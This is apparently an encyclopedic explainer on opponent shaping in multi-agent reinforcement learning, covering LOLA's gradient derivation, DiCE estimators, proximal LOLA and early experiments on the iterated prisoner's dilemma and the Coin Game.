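# Opponent shaping: steering other learners by modelling how they update

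## What does it mean to steer another learner through its updates?

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods for settings where several artificial agents learn at the same time. A shaping agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what another agent learns. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. For convenience, they use "opponent" to mean any other agent in the game, whether or not its interests conflict with one's own.

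Opponent shaping belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards while sharing an environment. It matters mostly in general-sum games, which fall between pure contests like chess and games where every agent receives the same reward. For example, two self-driving cars at a junction have different destinations but a common interest in not colliding. When agents in such games each pursue only their own reward, the results are often poor for all of them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, present opponent shaping as a remedy, and add that an agent can also use it to exploit the others.

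### Learning while the others learn

Here, an agent is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a rule that turns them into behaviour. A loss is a number that measures how badly the agent is doing. In a game with rewards, the loss is the negative of the expected reward. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a gradient step, which means computing the gradient and then moving the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate α sets how far they move.

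With a single agent, this amounts to walking downhill on a fixed landscape, and under a broad range of conditions the walk ends at a local minimum. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, start from the fact that this guarantee fails once several losses interact. In a differentiable game, as Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, define it, each player controls its own parameters and has its own loss, but every loss depends smoothly on everybody's parameters. For two players with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and losses L₁ and L₂, agent 1's gradient step is

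θ₁ ← θ₁ − α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ alone, since agent 1 can change only those parameters. Agent 2 takes a step of the same form on L₂. That step changes θ₂, and therefore the shape of the loss landscape that agent 1 was descending.

Matching pennies shows how badly this can go. Each player shows heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If x and y measure how far the first and second players lean towards heads, their losses are essentially L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. The balanced point x = y = 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Gradient descent moves the players away from it. A simultaneous step takes (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx), and as Letcher and colleagues show, this multiplies the squared distance from the balanced point by 1 + α². At α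 = 0.1, a pair that starts at distance 1 is at distance 1.64 after a hundred steps and continues to spiral outwards.

Each player correctly stepped downhill on its own loss every time, but the two steps together do not descend any single function. Such a function does exist in potential games, and simultaneous descent converges there. In other games, simultaneous descent may cycle, and without a common objective there is no obvious way to measure progress.

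Reinforcement learning researchers call the moving target non-stationarity. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes the usual training practice as myopic because each agent improves its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) without considering how its actions affect what the others learn later.

### Three ways to treat another learner

That myopic practice is called naive learning, and it consists only of the gradient step above. A naive learner does respond to the other agent, in the sense that its gradient depends on θ₂. But each time it computes a step, it treats the current θ₂ as fixed, even though θ₂ changes between steps.

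*Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) proposed that a player adjust its strategy in response to a forecast of the other player's strategy instead of the current one. In the notation used here, agent 1 computes the other's next step, Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂), and then takes its own gradient at θ₂ + Δθ₂. In matching pennies, agent 1 forecasts that y will become y + αx, so its gradient is y + αx instead of the naive learner's y. If both players predict, this correction turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the pair that started at distance 1 is at distance 0.61 after a hundred steps.

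Zhang and Lesser proved a general version of this for games with two players and two actions each. Earlier work had shown that the average payoffs of plain gradient learners in such games converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, though the learners' strategies may never settle. With prediction, the strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if only one player predicts. The forecast must be short, because if it reaches too far ahead, the players can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. The predicting player also needs to know the other's current strategy and either its gradient or its payoffs.

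Policy prediction still takes agent 2's next step as given. But L₂ depends on θ₁, so agent 2's gradient, and therefore its step, also depends on θ₁. Agent 1 can choose θ₁ to influence that step, which is called shaping. The shaper affects the other agent's parameters only indirectly, by altering the situation from which that agent's own learning rule computes an update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes this as a change in the assumptions of reinforcement learning, from a stationary environment to one that contains other learners.

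An agent that predicts another learner's next step and an agent that shapes it can both start from the same expression, L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the agent's loss after the other's step. They differ in how they differentiate it. Letcher and colleagues state this difference exactly using a stop-gradient, which keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant during differentiation (stop_gradient in TensorFlow, detach in PyTorch). For example, the derivative of x · x is 2x, but with a stop-gradient on the second factor it is x. An agent that applies a stop-gradient to Δθ₂ anticipates the other's step and responds to it, which is policy prediction. Letcher and colleagues call this variant LookAhead. A shaping agent omits the stop-gradient, so its derivative includes an extra term for its own influence on Δθ₂.

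In matching pennies the expression is x(y + αx). Its derivative is y + αx with the stop-gradient, as before, and y + 2αx without it. The additional αx comes from the player's influence on the other player's update. Here it only strengthens the correction that prediction already provided, because players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating. Two shapers get from distance 1 to 0.22 from the equilibrium in a hundred steps. In general-sum games the extra term can point in a very different direction from that correction.

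Letcher and colleagues object to it on the grounds of timing. If both agents update simultaneously, agent 2 computes its step from the old θ₁ and cannot respond to the new one until the next round. So the derivative includes an influence that agent 1 does not yet have. The influence arrives one step late, which probably matters little when both agents change slowly and nothing else intervenes.

The idea of differentiating through an opponent's learning steps is older than LOLA. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trace it to a 2008 suggestion by Barak Pearlmutter and Jeffrey Siskind for minimax problems, in which one side minimises what the other maximises. They applied it to two neural networks, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that classifies samples as real or generated. They computed the generator's loss after several simulated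 discriminator updates and differentiated through all of them. In a small test in which the discriminator lagged behind, training needed five simulated updates to succeed, or ten with stop-gradients between them.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test for shaping is a game in which naive learners do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with agent 1's first in each pair:

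| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

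When a game is repeated, a player can make its behaviour depend on what the other did. But if both players know which round is last, they should defect in that round, hence also in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do not always do so. In an early experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, sophisticated subjects departed from unconditional defection, the equilibrium strategy of the repeated game they were playing. The machine learning version avoids the problem by having no last round. Each round counts for slightly less than the one before, with a discount factor that Foerster and colleagues set to 0.96.

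They also restrict each agent to a memory of one round. Five probabilities then specify a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Learning adjusts these five numbers. Given both agents' probabilities, one can calculate each agent's expected discounted payoff exactly, and with it the loss and the gradient.

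Within a match, an agent's five probabilities stay fixed and it reacts to moves only as its policy dictates, so it can retaliate without learning anything. Learning happens between matches, when the probabilities change, and a shaper tries to influence that change.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its probability of cooperating is 1 at the start, 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after cooperating against a defector, 1 after defecting against a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. For always-defect, all five probabilities are 0. Each policy is an equilibrium when both players adopt it, but for different reasons.

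Against a player that always defects, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and doesn't change what the opponent does later, so the best reply is to defect as well, and both players receive −2 a round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating also lowers the current payoff by 1, but the opponent then cooperates in the next round, which raises the player's payoff by 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 after discounting. Defecting therefore never improves the player's total return. A player that always cooperates averages −1 a round, while one that always defects receives 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, a discounted average of −1.92. The same calculation shows that tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium if the discount factor falls below one half. Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are only two of infinitely many equilibria, which is why the learning rule matters so much to where two agents end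 up.

Naive learners mostly end up defecting. If two agents each cooperate half the time whatever has happened, neither responds to the other's last move. Each therefore faces the same choice as in a single round, where cooperating averages −2 and defecting −1. Both gradients point towards less cooperation in every state, and following them leads the agents towards always defecting, where cooperating still only lowers an agent's payoff. Forecasting the other's next learning step does not help much, because the predicted agent is slightly less cooperative and just as unresponsive. Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents mostly defect too.

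A shaper's gradient in the same position also accounts for how its own policy affects the other agent's learning. Suppose agent 1 reacts only to agent 2's last move, and let d be agent 1's chance of cooperating after agent 2 cooperates minus its chance after agent 2 defects. Cooperating rather than defecting lowers agent 2's immediate payoff by 1 and adds 2 × 0.96 × d in the next round. Agent 2's gradient therefore points toward cooperation if d is above about 0.52 and toward defection if it is below. Tit-for-tat has d = 1, and the indifferent coin-flipper has d = 0, so agent 1 can reverse the direction of agent 2's learning by changing only its own five probabilities.

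Even below the threshold, widening the gap slows agent 2's drift towards defection, and every cooperative move by agent 2 is worth 2 to agent 1. A naive learner's gradient accounts for the payoff the learner gives up by answering cooperation with cooperation, but not for this gain, which comes only through a change in agent 2's policy. The shaping term adds this gain to the gradient.

Agent 1 does not have to be fair to steer agent 2. A gap a little above 0.52 is enough to keep agent 2 learning to cooperate, even if agent 1 keeps defecting a good part of the time. Tit-for-tat would also teach agent 2 to cooperate, but it would leave the two with equal payoffs. Both policies count as shaping, so we can't predict from the definition alone what an agent will do once its training credits it for changing another learner.

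## How does an agent differentiate through someone else's learning step?

A LOLA agent minimises its loss after the opponent's next step, L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), and assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so

Δθ₂ = −η ∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. It needs its own symbol because it may differ from agent 2's actual learning rate, as Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLA*.

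### The three terms of the gradient

If the predicted step is small, agent 1 can approximate its future loss by its present loss plus slope times step, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ L₁(θ₁, θ₂) + ∇₂L₁(θ₁, θ₂) · Δθ₂

The list ∇₂L₁ records how agent 1's loss changes with each of agent 2's parameters. Agent 1 now differentiates the right-hand side with respect to θ₁. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule adds two terms to agent 1's ordinary gradient:

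- own gradient: ∇₁L₁
- anticipation term: (∇₁∇₂L₁) Δθ₂
- shaping term: −η (∇₁∇₂L₂) ∇₂L₁

The symbol ∇₁∇₂ stands for a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row for each of agent 1's parameters and one column for each of agent 2's. Each entry measures how much the slope along one of agent 2's parameters changes when one of agent 1's parameters changes.

The anticipation term adjusts agent 1's gradient for agent 2's upcoming step. In the shaping term, ∇₂L₁ is the direction in which changing agent 2's parameters raises agent 1's loss fastest, and ∇₁∇₂L₂ measures how agent 2's gradient changes with θ₁. Their product gives the direction to change θ₁ so that agent 2's next step lowers L₁. The product is zero if θ₁ does not affect agent 2's gradient or if L₁ does not depend on agent 2's parameters.

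The methods met so far differ only in which of these terms they keep:

| Method | Own gradient | Anticipation | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no |
| LookAhead | yes | yes | no |
| LOLA as first published | yes | no | yes |
| LOLA with all terms | yes | yes | yes |

The original LOLA paper dropped the anticipation term by treating ∇₂L₁ as a constant during differentiation. Foerster and colleagues explained that their method was about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term because their more stable version of LOLA depends on it.

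How much the omission matters depends on the game. The anticipation term is −η (∇₁∇₂L₁) ∇₂L₂, which is the shaping term with the two losses exchanged. If one loss is a fixed multiple of the other, as in a zero-sum game or a game of pure common interest, the two terms are identical. LOLA as first published is then the same algorithm as LookAhead, up to the Taylor approximation. In matching pennies, for example, both use the gradient y + αx. A good result for the original LOLA in a zero-sum game is therefore no evidence that shaping achieved anything that anticipation alone would not have. The two terms differ only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

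An agent can also skip the Taylor expansion. What Willi and colleagues call exact LOLA differentiates L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, and the chain rule then gives two terms:

∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) − η (∇₁∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)) ∇₂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

This exact version combines the own gradient and the anticipation term into a single gradient, taken at agent 2's predicted parameters. It differs from the three-term version by an amount proportional to η². The difference is negligible when the predicted step is small, but when the step is large, only the exact version gives the true slope of the loss after the step.

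Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove that this split into a direct part and a shaping part holds for any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule that includes the shaper's parameters. LOLA is the case where the state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a gradient step. Differentiating through that step requires second derivatives because the step already contains a gradient. Sane and colleagues instead use the opponent's belief about which hidden role the shaper has in a game as the state. The opponent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, and the shaper needs only first derivatives to differentiate through this update.

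### A learner that copies

A game with one number per player shows what the shaping term does. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not a published experiment. Agent 1 sets x and agent 2 sets y, with losses

L₁ = 0.05x² + 0.5(y − 1)²

L₂ = 0.5(y − x)²

Agent 1 does best when y is close to 1, but it does not control y, and it incurs a small penalty for moving x away from 0. Agent 2's loss depends only on how far y is from x, so agent 2 learns to copy x.

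A naive agent 1 has the gradient 0.1x. Since y does not appear in it, agent 1 lowers x to 0, agent 2 follows, and agent 1 ends with a loss of 0.5. LookAhead does no better. It lets agent 1 predict that y will move towards x, but agent 1's slope in x is the same for every y. The mixed second derivative of L₁ and the anticipation term are therefore both zero, so the prediction doesn't change how agent 1 updates x.

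For the shaping term, agent 1 needs ∇₁∇₂L₂, which is −1, and ∇₂L₁, which is y − 1. The term is therefore η(y − 1), and the complete LOLA gradient is

0.1x + η(y − 1)

While y is below 1, the second part is negative and pushes x up during gradient descent. Learning stops when this gradient is zero and agent 2 has caught up (y = x), which gives x = η/(0.1 + η). With η = 0.1, x and y both settle at 0.5, and agent 1's loss falls to 0.1375. Exact LOLA ends at the same point, because the predicted step is zero once y equals x.

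This resting point is not a Nash equilibrium. If y were held fixed at 0.5, agent 1 could lower its loss by 0.0125 by moving x back to 0. Agent 1 stays because its gradient accounts for how y would follow.

Agent 1 could still do much better than 0.1375. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 2 closes a tenth of the gap between y and x at each step. If agent 1 raises x by 1 and keeps it there, y will eventually rise by 1 as well, but one-step LOLA credits agent 1 with a rise of only 0.1. An agent that looks K steps ahead with x held fixed counts 1 − 0.9ᴷ of the effect. Replacing η in the formula for x by this share gives the other rows of the table:

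| Agent 1's method | Share of the effect on y that it counts | Final x and y | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning or LookAhead | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-step LOLA | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.1375 | 0 |
| Ten-step look-ahead | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Unlimited horizon | 1 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0 |

With an unlimited horizon, agent 1 in effect substitutes y = x into its own loss and minimises 0.05x² + 0.5(x − 1)². It stops short of 1 only because the 0.05x² term penalises larger x. A horizon of ten steps gives almost all of the gain, but the number needed depends on how fast the other agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists the restriction to immediate effects among LOLA's main limitations.

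The K-step calculation has the same structure in games with many parameters. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) write it out in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* for a family of methods that differentiate through learning steps, including LOLA. Each simulated step contributes its own mixed second derivative. Every later step then multiplies that contribution by I − η∇₂∇₂L₂, where I is the identity matrix, because later learning partly overwrites earlier learning. In the copying game this factor is 0.9, and the ten contributions are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 0.65.

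The example also shows that the look-ahead rate η in LOLA affects where the agents settle, whereas a small enough learning rate in ordinary gradient descent affects only how fast they get there. With η = 0.01 the two numbers settle at about 0.09, and with η = 1 at about 0.91, whatever agent 2's true learning rate is. An agent that misjudges how fast the other learns will therefore settle at a different value, even if it is right about everything else.

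Agent 2's loss is zero in every row, so someone who monitored only that loss could not tell whether agent 1 had moved agent 2 by 0.91 or not at all. The steering is harmless here because agent 2's loss depends only on how well the numbers match. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2's loss also depends on where agent 1 steers it, so the steering can harm it.

### When losses can only be sampled

In the copying game and in the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, agent 1 can write the losses as formulas and differentiate them. In most environments, the agents have no such formulas and have to estimate every derivative from the episodes they play and the rewards they observe.

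Reinforcement learning's standard method for computing first derivatives is the policy gradient. An agent's parameters change only how probable a given episode is, not its loss. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the average, over sampled episodes, of each episode's loss times the gradient of its log-probability. An agent can compute the gradient of the log-probability from its own policy, without a formula for the environment.

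Foerster and colleagues extended this to the mixed second derivative that LOLA needs. Given the situation, the two agents choose their actions independently, so the log-probability of an episode splits into a part that depends on θ₁ and a part that depends on θ₂. If ℓ₂ is agent 2's total discounted loss in an episode, and log π₁ and log π₂ are the summed log-probabilities of each agent's actions, then

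∇₁∇₂L₂ = average of ℓ₂ (∇₁ log π₁)(∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ

The superscript T turns the second list from a column into a row, so the product is a matrix. The formula weights agent 2's loss by how strongly the episode's actions depended on both agents' parameters at once. It is exact on average. A refinement weights each round's loss using only the actions up to that round, since later actions cannot have caused it.

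A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows that the formula works and why it is noisy. Suppose each agent's only parameter is its probability of cooperating, which is one half for both. The derivative of the log-probability is +2 for an agent that cooperated and −2 for one that defected. Agent 2's loss is 1 if both cooperate, 0 if it alone defects, 3 if it alone cooperates, and 2 if both defect. These four outcomes are equally likely and give the estimates 4, 0, −12 and 8, respectively.

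Their average of 0 is correct because, in a single round, defecting saves agent 2 the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't affect agent 2's gradient. But three of the four episodes suggest a large effect in one direction or the other, and the standard deviation is about 7.5. Averaging over 64 episodes reduces the typical error to about 0.9, which is still nearly as large as agent 2's ordinary gradient of 1 in this game. Averaging over 4,000 episodes reduces the error to 0.12.

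The difficulty grows with the length of the game, because each round's loss is multiplied by a sum over all of agent 1's actions so far and another over all of agent 2's. Foerster and colleagues trained on batches of 4,000 episodes. To shape an opponent that is itself a shaper, agent 1 would need third derivatives, which they considered hard to estimate from samples because of the high variance.

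### Differentiating a sample twice

Deriving such formulas by hand is laborious, so researchers normally use software to differentiate. When losses are sampled, they must give the software a function whose derivative is the policy gradient. The usual choice, called a surrogate loss, multiplies the log-probability of the actions by the observed loss, which is treated as a constant. Differentiating the surrogate loss once gives the correct result.

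Differentiating the surrogate loss a second time can give the wrong result. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-parameter example whose true second derivative is −4, while the surrogate method yields −2. In that example, the parameter affects both the loss for each outcome and the outcome's probability. The correct second derivative includes a term that combines these two effects, but the surrogate omits it because it treats the observed loss as a constant.

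The problem is worse for opponent shaping because agent 2's surrogate loss contains only the log-probabilities of agent 2's actions and a fixed number. Agent 1's parameters, θ₁, influenced that number but don't appear in the loss. Differentiating agent 2's learning step with respect to θ₁ therefore returns zero, and the shaping term vanishes. A programmer trying to implement LOLA this way would get LookAhead instead, with no error message.

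DiCE repairs this with an operator that its inventors named MagicBox. Let τ be the sum of the log-probabilities of a set of actions, and let ⊥ be the stop-gradient. The operator is

□ = exp(τ − ⊥τ)

The operator □ = exp(τ − stop-gradient(τ)) always equals exp(0) = 1, so multiplying a loss by it doesn't change the loss's value. But the stop-gradient excludes the second τ from differentiation, so the derivative of □ is □ times the gradient of τ, which is the factor the policy gradient requires. Differentiating again produces the next factor from the remaining □. For a game, agent 1 multiplies each round's loss by the □ of all actions both agents have taken up to that round, then adds up the rounds. Foerster and colleagues prove that repeatedly differentiating this sum gives estimates that are correct on average for derivatives of any order. With 100,000 samples in the iterated prisoner's dilemma,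 their estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives.

LOLA-DiCE, the resulting training method, runs as follows:

1. Agent 1 makes a private copy of agent 2's parameters.
2. It simulates episodes between its own policy and the copy.
3. It updates the copy by one gradient step on agent 2's loss, and keeps a record of how that step depended on θ₁.
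4. It repeats the simulation and the update as often as it wants to look ahead.
5. It simulates a last batch of episodes against the updated copy, and differentiates its own loss through the entire record.

This is exact LOLA, without the Taylor approximation, and it permits any number of look-ahead steps. Foerster and colleagues report that it learned well with batches of 64 episodes, a size at which the original LOLA showed no stable learning. The mixed second derivative of the DiCE sum is the same expression that the LOLA paper derived by hand, with the same noise. For a single look-ahead step, the improvement therefore presumably comes from other changes, such as dropping the Taylor approximation and sampling new episodes after the predicted step.

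Small batches have not been enough for everyone. Liu and colleagues also ran LOLA-DiCE on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, over ten random seeds. It failed when they estimated the opponent's step from 128 episodes and succeeded with 1,024. Different settings may explain the disagreement, but 128 episodes is not a safe default.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to a bias that an unbiased estimator like DiCE does not remove. Agent 1 estimates the opponent's next parameters from a sample, so they are slightly wrong, and then evaluates its own gradient at those parameters. Even if the errors in the parameters average out to zero, the errors in the gradient generally do not. For instance, −1 and 1 average to 0, but their squares average to 1. Their upper bound on this bias shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, and it grows with every further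 look-ahead step because each step starts from the previous step's errors. Reusing reweighted episodes from earlier updates improved the results.

Subtracting a baseline, meaning a typical loss, from each observed loss before multiplying can reduce the noise without changing the average estimate. In the single-round example, subtracting the mean loss of 1.5 lowers the standard deviation from 7.5 to 4.5. DiCE had a baseline for first derivatives, but Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) observe in *Loaded DiCE* that it did not reduce the variance of higher derivatives. They rearranged the sum so that each action is multiplied by its advantage, the estimated difference between that action's result and the usual result in that situation. They also added a setting that discounts the influence of actions far in the past, which lowers the variance further but adds some bias.

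Agent 1 can compute the shaping term without storing the second-derivative matrix, which would have 10¹² entries for two networks with a million parameters each. The term uses only the matrix's product with the list ∇₂L₁. To get that product, agent 1 holds ∇₂L₁ constant, takes its dot product with ∇₂L₂, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to θ₁. This takes roughly as much computation as one more gradient.

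Memory becomes a problem when the look-ahead is long. To differentiate through K simulated steps, the software must store the computation graph, a record of every step, until it computes the final gradient. Each extra step adds a batch of episodes and a copy of the opponent's parameters to this record. On a given machine, a longer look-ahead therefore leaves room for fewer episodes per step, even though more are needed because errors accumulate.

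### Guessing the opponent's parameters

Everything so far presupposes that agent 1 can read θ₂. Two programs that one laboratory trains together may allow this, but a competitor's system will not. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which agent 1 infers the parameters from behaviour. It observes agent 2's actions and the situations in which agent 2 took them, and chooses the parameters under which those actions would have been most probable:

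θ̂₂ = the θ₂ that maximises Σ log π₂(action | situation)

Agent 1 estimates agent 2's policy parameters, θ₂, by maximum likelihood. Because agent 2 keeps learning, agent 1 has to keep refitting this model to recent data. It then substitutes the estimate, θ̂₂, for θ₂ in the LOLA gradient.

The fitted model describes what agent 2 does now, but shaping requires predicting how agent 2 will change. To do that, agent 1 must also know agent 2's learning rule, its learning rate, and its loss, which appears in the estimator of the mixed second derivative. Agent 1 can't observe any of these directly from agent 2's moves. If both agents have been cooperating for a long time, agent 1 also has little recent evidence of how agent 2 responds to a defection, which is the evidence that matters most for reciprocity.

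Even a perfect model of the opponent's behaviour doesn't determine the predicted learning step. Many different sets of parameters produce the same policy, because a neural network's internal units can be rearranged without changing what the network does. Foerster and colleagues treated this as a source of noise and bias, and their agents learned to cooperate less reliably when they had to infer each other's parameters. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, make a stronger objection. A gradient step depends on the current parameters, so two models that behave identically now can predict different learning by the opponent. They conclude that LOLA is ill-specified when the opponent's parameters have to be inferred.

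The copying game shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose agent 1 describes agent 2 by a parameter w, with y = 2w. This changes only agent 1's description of agent 2, but a gradient step on w with rate 0.1 moves y four times as far as the same step on y itself. One factor of two comes from the gradient, which is twice as large with respect to w, and the other comes from converting w back into y. LOLA therefore behaves as if η were 0.4, and x and y settle at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

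In larger games, a change of coordinates can determine whether the agents cooperate at all. Zhao and colleagues re-expressed the five-number policies of the iterated prisoner's dilemma through an invertible change of coordinates, so every policy remained available. LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the original coordinates but not in the new ones. The researchers also gave two networks of the same architecture different weights that produced the same policy. After a single LOLA update, the two networks had very different policies.

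Zhao and colleagues' remedy is proximal LOLA, or POLA. Agent 1 replaces the gradient step with a search for the policy that minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from its old policy, and it assumes that agent 2 does the same. The penalty measures how much the agent's behaviour changes, not how far its parameters move. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the minimum is unique, models that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. Practical versions approximate these nested minimisations with repeated gradient steps, because solving them exactly is usually infeasible. The sampled version also needs a simulator in which agent 1 can play against policies that agent 2 has not yet adopted.

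POLA makes the prediction well defined, but not necessarily correct. When a real opponent learns by gradient descent, the result of its next step depends on its particular weights. Two opponents that currently play identically may therefore learn different things from the same episode, but POLA will make the same prediction for both. Telling them apart would require access to their actual weights or observations of how they have changed in the past.

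## What did the first experiments show?

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in games small enough for them to compute every loss and derivative exactly. They trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents and 50 pairs of naive learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, and did the same for matching pennies played over many rounds. They then repeated both comparisons with derivatives estimated from sampled episodes. Standard deviations are in brackets:

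| Pair | Tit-for-tat play | Reward per round, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies | Reward per round, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

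Mutual cooperation gives −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. LOLA pairs with exact gradients scored close to the mutual cooperation value. The result held up when Lee and colleagues reran the exact-gradient version in 2026, with LOLA scoring −1.04 and naive learners −1.98.

The naive learners' 20.8% is probably not the share of pairs that learned tit-for-tat, but how often both agents act as tit-for-tat prescribes, averaged over the five situations that a policy covers. Two agents that always defect do this only after mutual defection, which is one situation in five, so they would score 20%. If a fifth of the naive pairs had learned tit-for-tat, their mean reward would have been about −1.8. The reported mean and standard deviation instead fit 49 pairs that always defect and one that cooperates. If this interpretation is right, the 81.0% is not a share of runs either.

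In matching pennies, every pair's payoffs average zero, so their spread is more informative than their mean. Naive learners learned nearly deterministic strategies, which an opponent can easily exploit, while LOLA agents learned to play heads half the time. But LookAhead would have followed the same gradient in a zero-sum game, so this result is little evidence for shaping.

### LOLA against other learning rules

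Good results between two LOLA agents don't show that a self-interested agent would want to use LOLA. For that, Foerster and colleagues paired different learning rules in the prisoner's dilemma. They included second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent and therefore needs third derivatives. Each entry is the reward per round of the agent named on the left:

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
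|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whatever its opponent uses. Second-order LOLA, which models the opponent one level deeper, does worse than plain LOLA against both a LOLA agent (−1.17 versus −1.04) and a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues took this as a first sign that LOLA would not lead to an arms race of ever higher derivatives.

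A naive learner also earns a higher reward against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner (−1.54 rather than −1.99), but the LOLA agent's reward improves more. Only later work explained why two agents that each seek this advantage end up reciprocating.

The conclusion about arms races rests on one game, one step size and an incomplete table. If two second-order agents did well enough together, they might have no reason to go back to plain LOLA. More importantly, every rival in the table follows local gradients. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that an adversary using global search might well exploit a LOLA learner. Letcher and colleagues showed that LOLA can push agents away from a Nash equilibrium, so the parameters may not settle even if no agent gains by changing its learning rule.

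Foerster and colleagues also ran a round-robin tournament in which each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA competed against four older algorithms: two forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action; policy hill-climbing; and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which learns at different speeds when winning and losing. LOLA had the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. None of the four older algorithms can shape an opponent, so the tournament did not test LOLA against learners that were trying to steer it.

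Lee and colleagues' tournament came closer to the missing test. It included M-FOS and SHAPER, two shapers that do not differentiate through the opponent's learning. LOLA, which here had to infer its opponents' policies from their moves, came second of nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma, behind Lee and colleagues' own method. M-FOS outscored LOLA by 1.66 to 1.53 points a round, and SHAPER outscored it by 1.92 to 1.77. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 3 points a round, so LOLA lost far more from the lack of cooperation than from being outscored.

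### The Coin Game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one action. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich designed the Coin Game so that cooperating takes a sequence of moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one red or blue coin at a time. An agent gets 1 point for moving onto a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. A new coin then appears at a random place.

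Each agent has an incentive to take every coin. If both do so, about half the coins they take are the wrong colour, and each agent averages zero reward. If each takes only its own colour, both average more than zero. Nobody can write the expected reward as a formula here, because each policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier steps. Foerster and colleagues therefore used the sampled version of LOLA.

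Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

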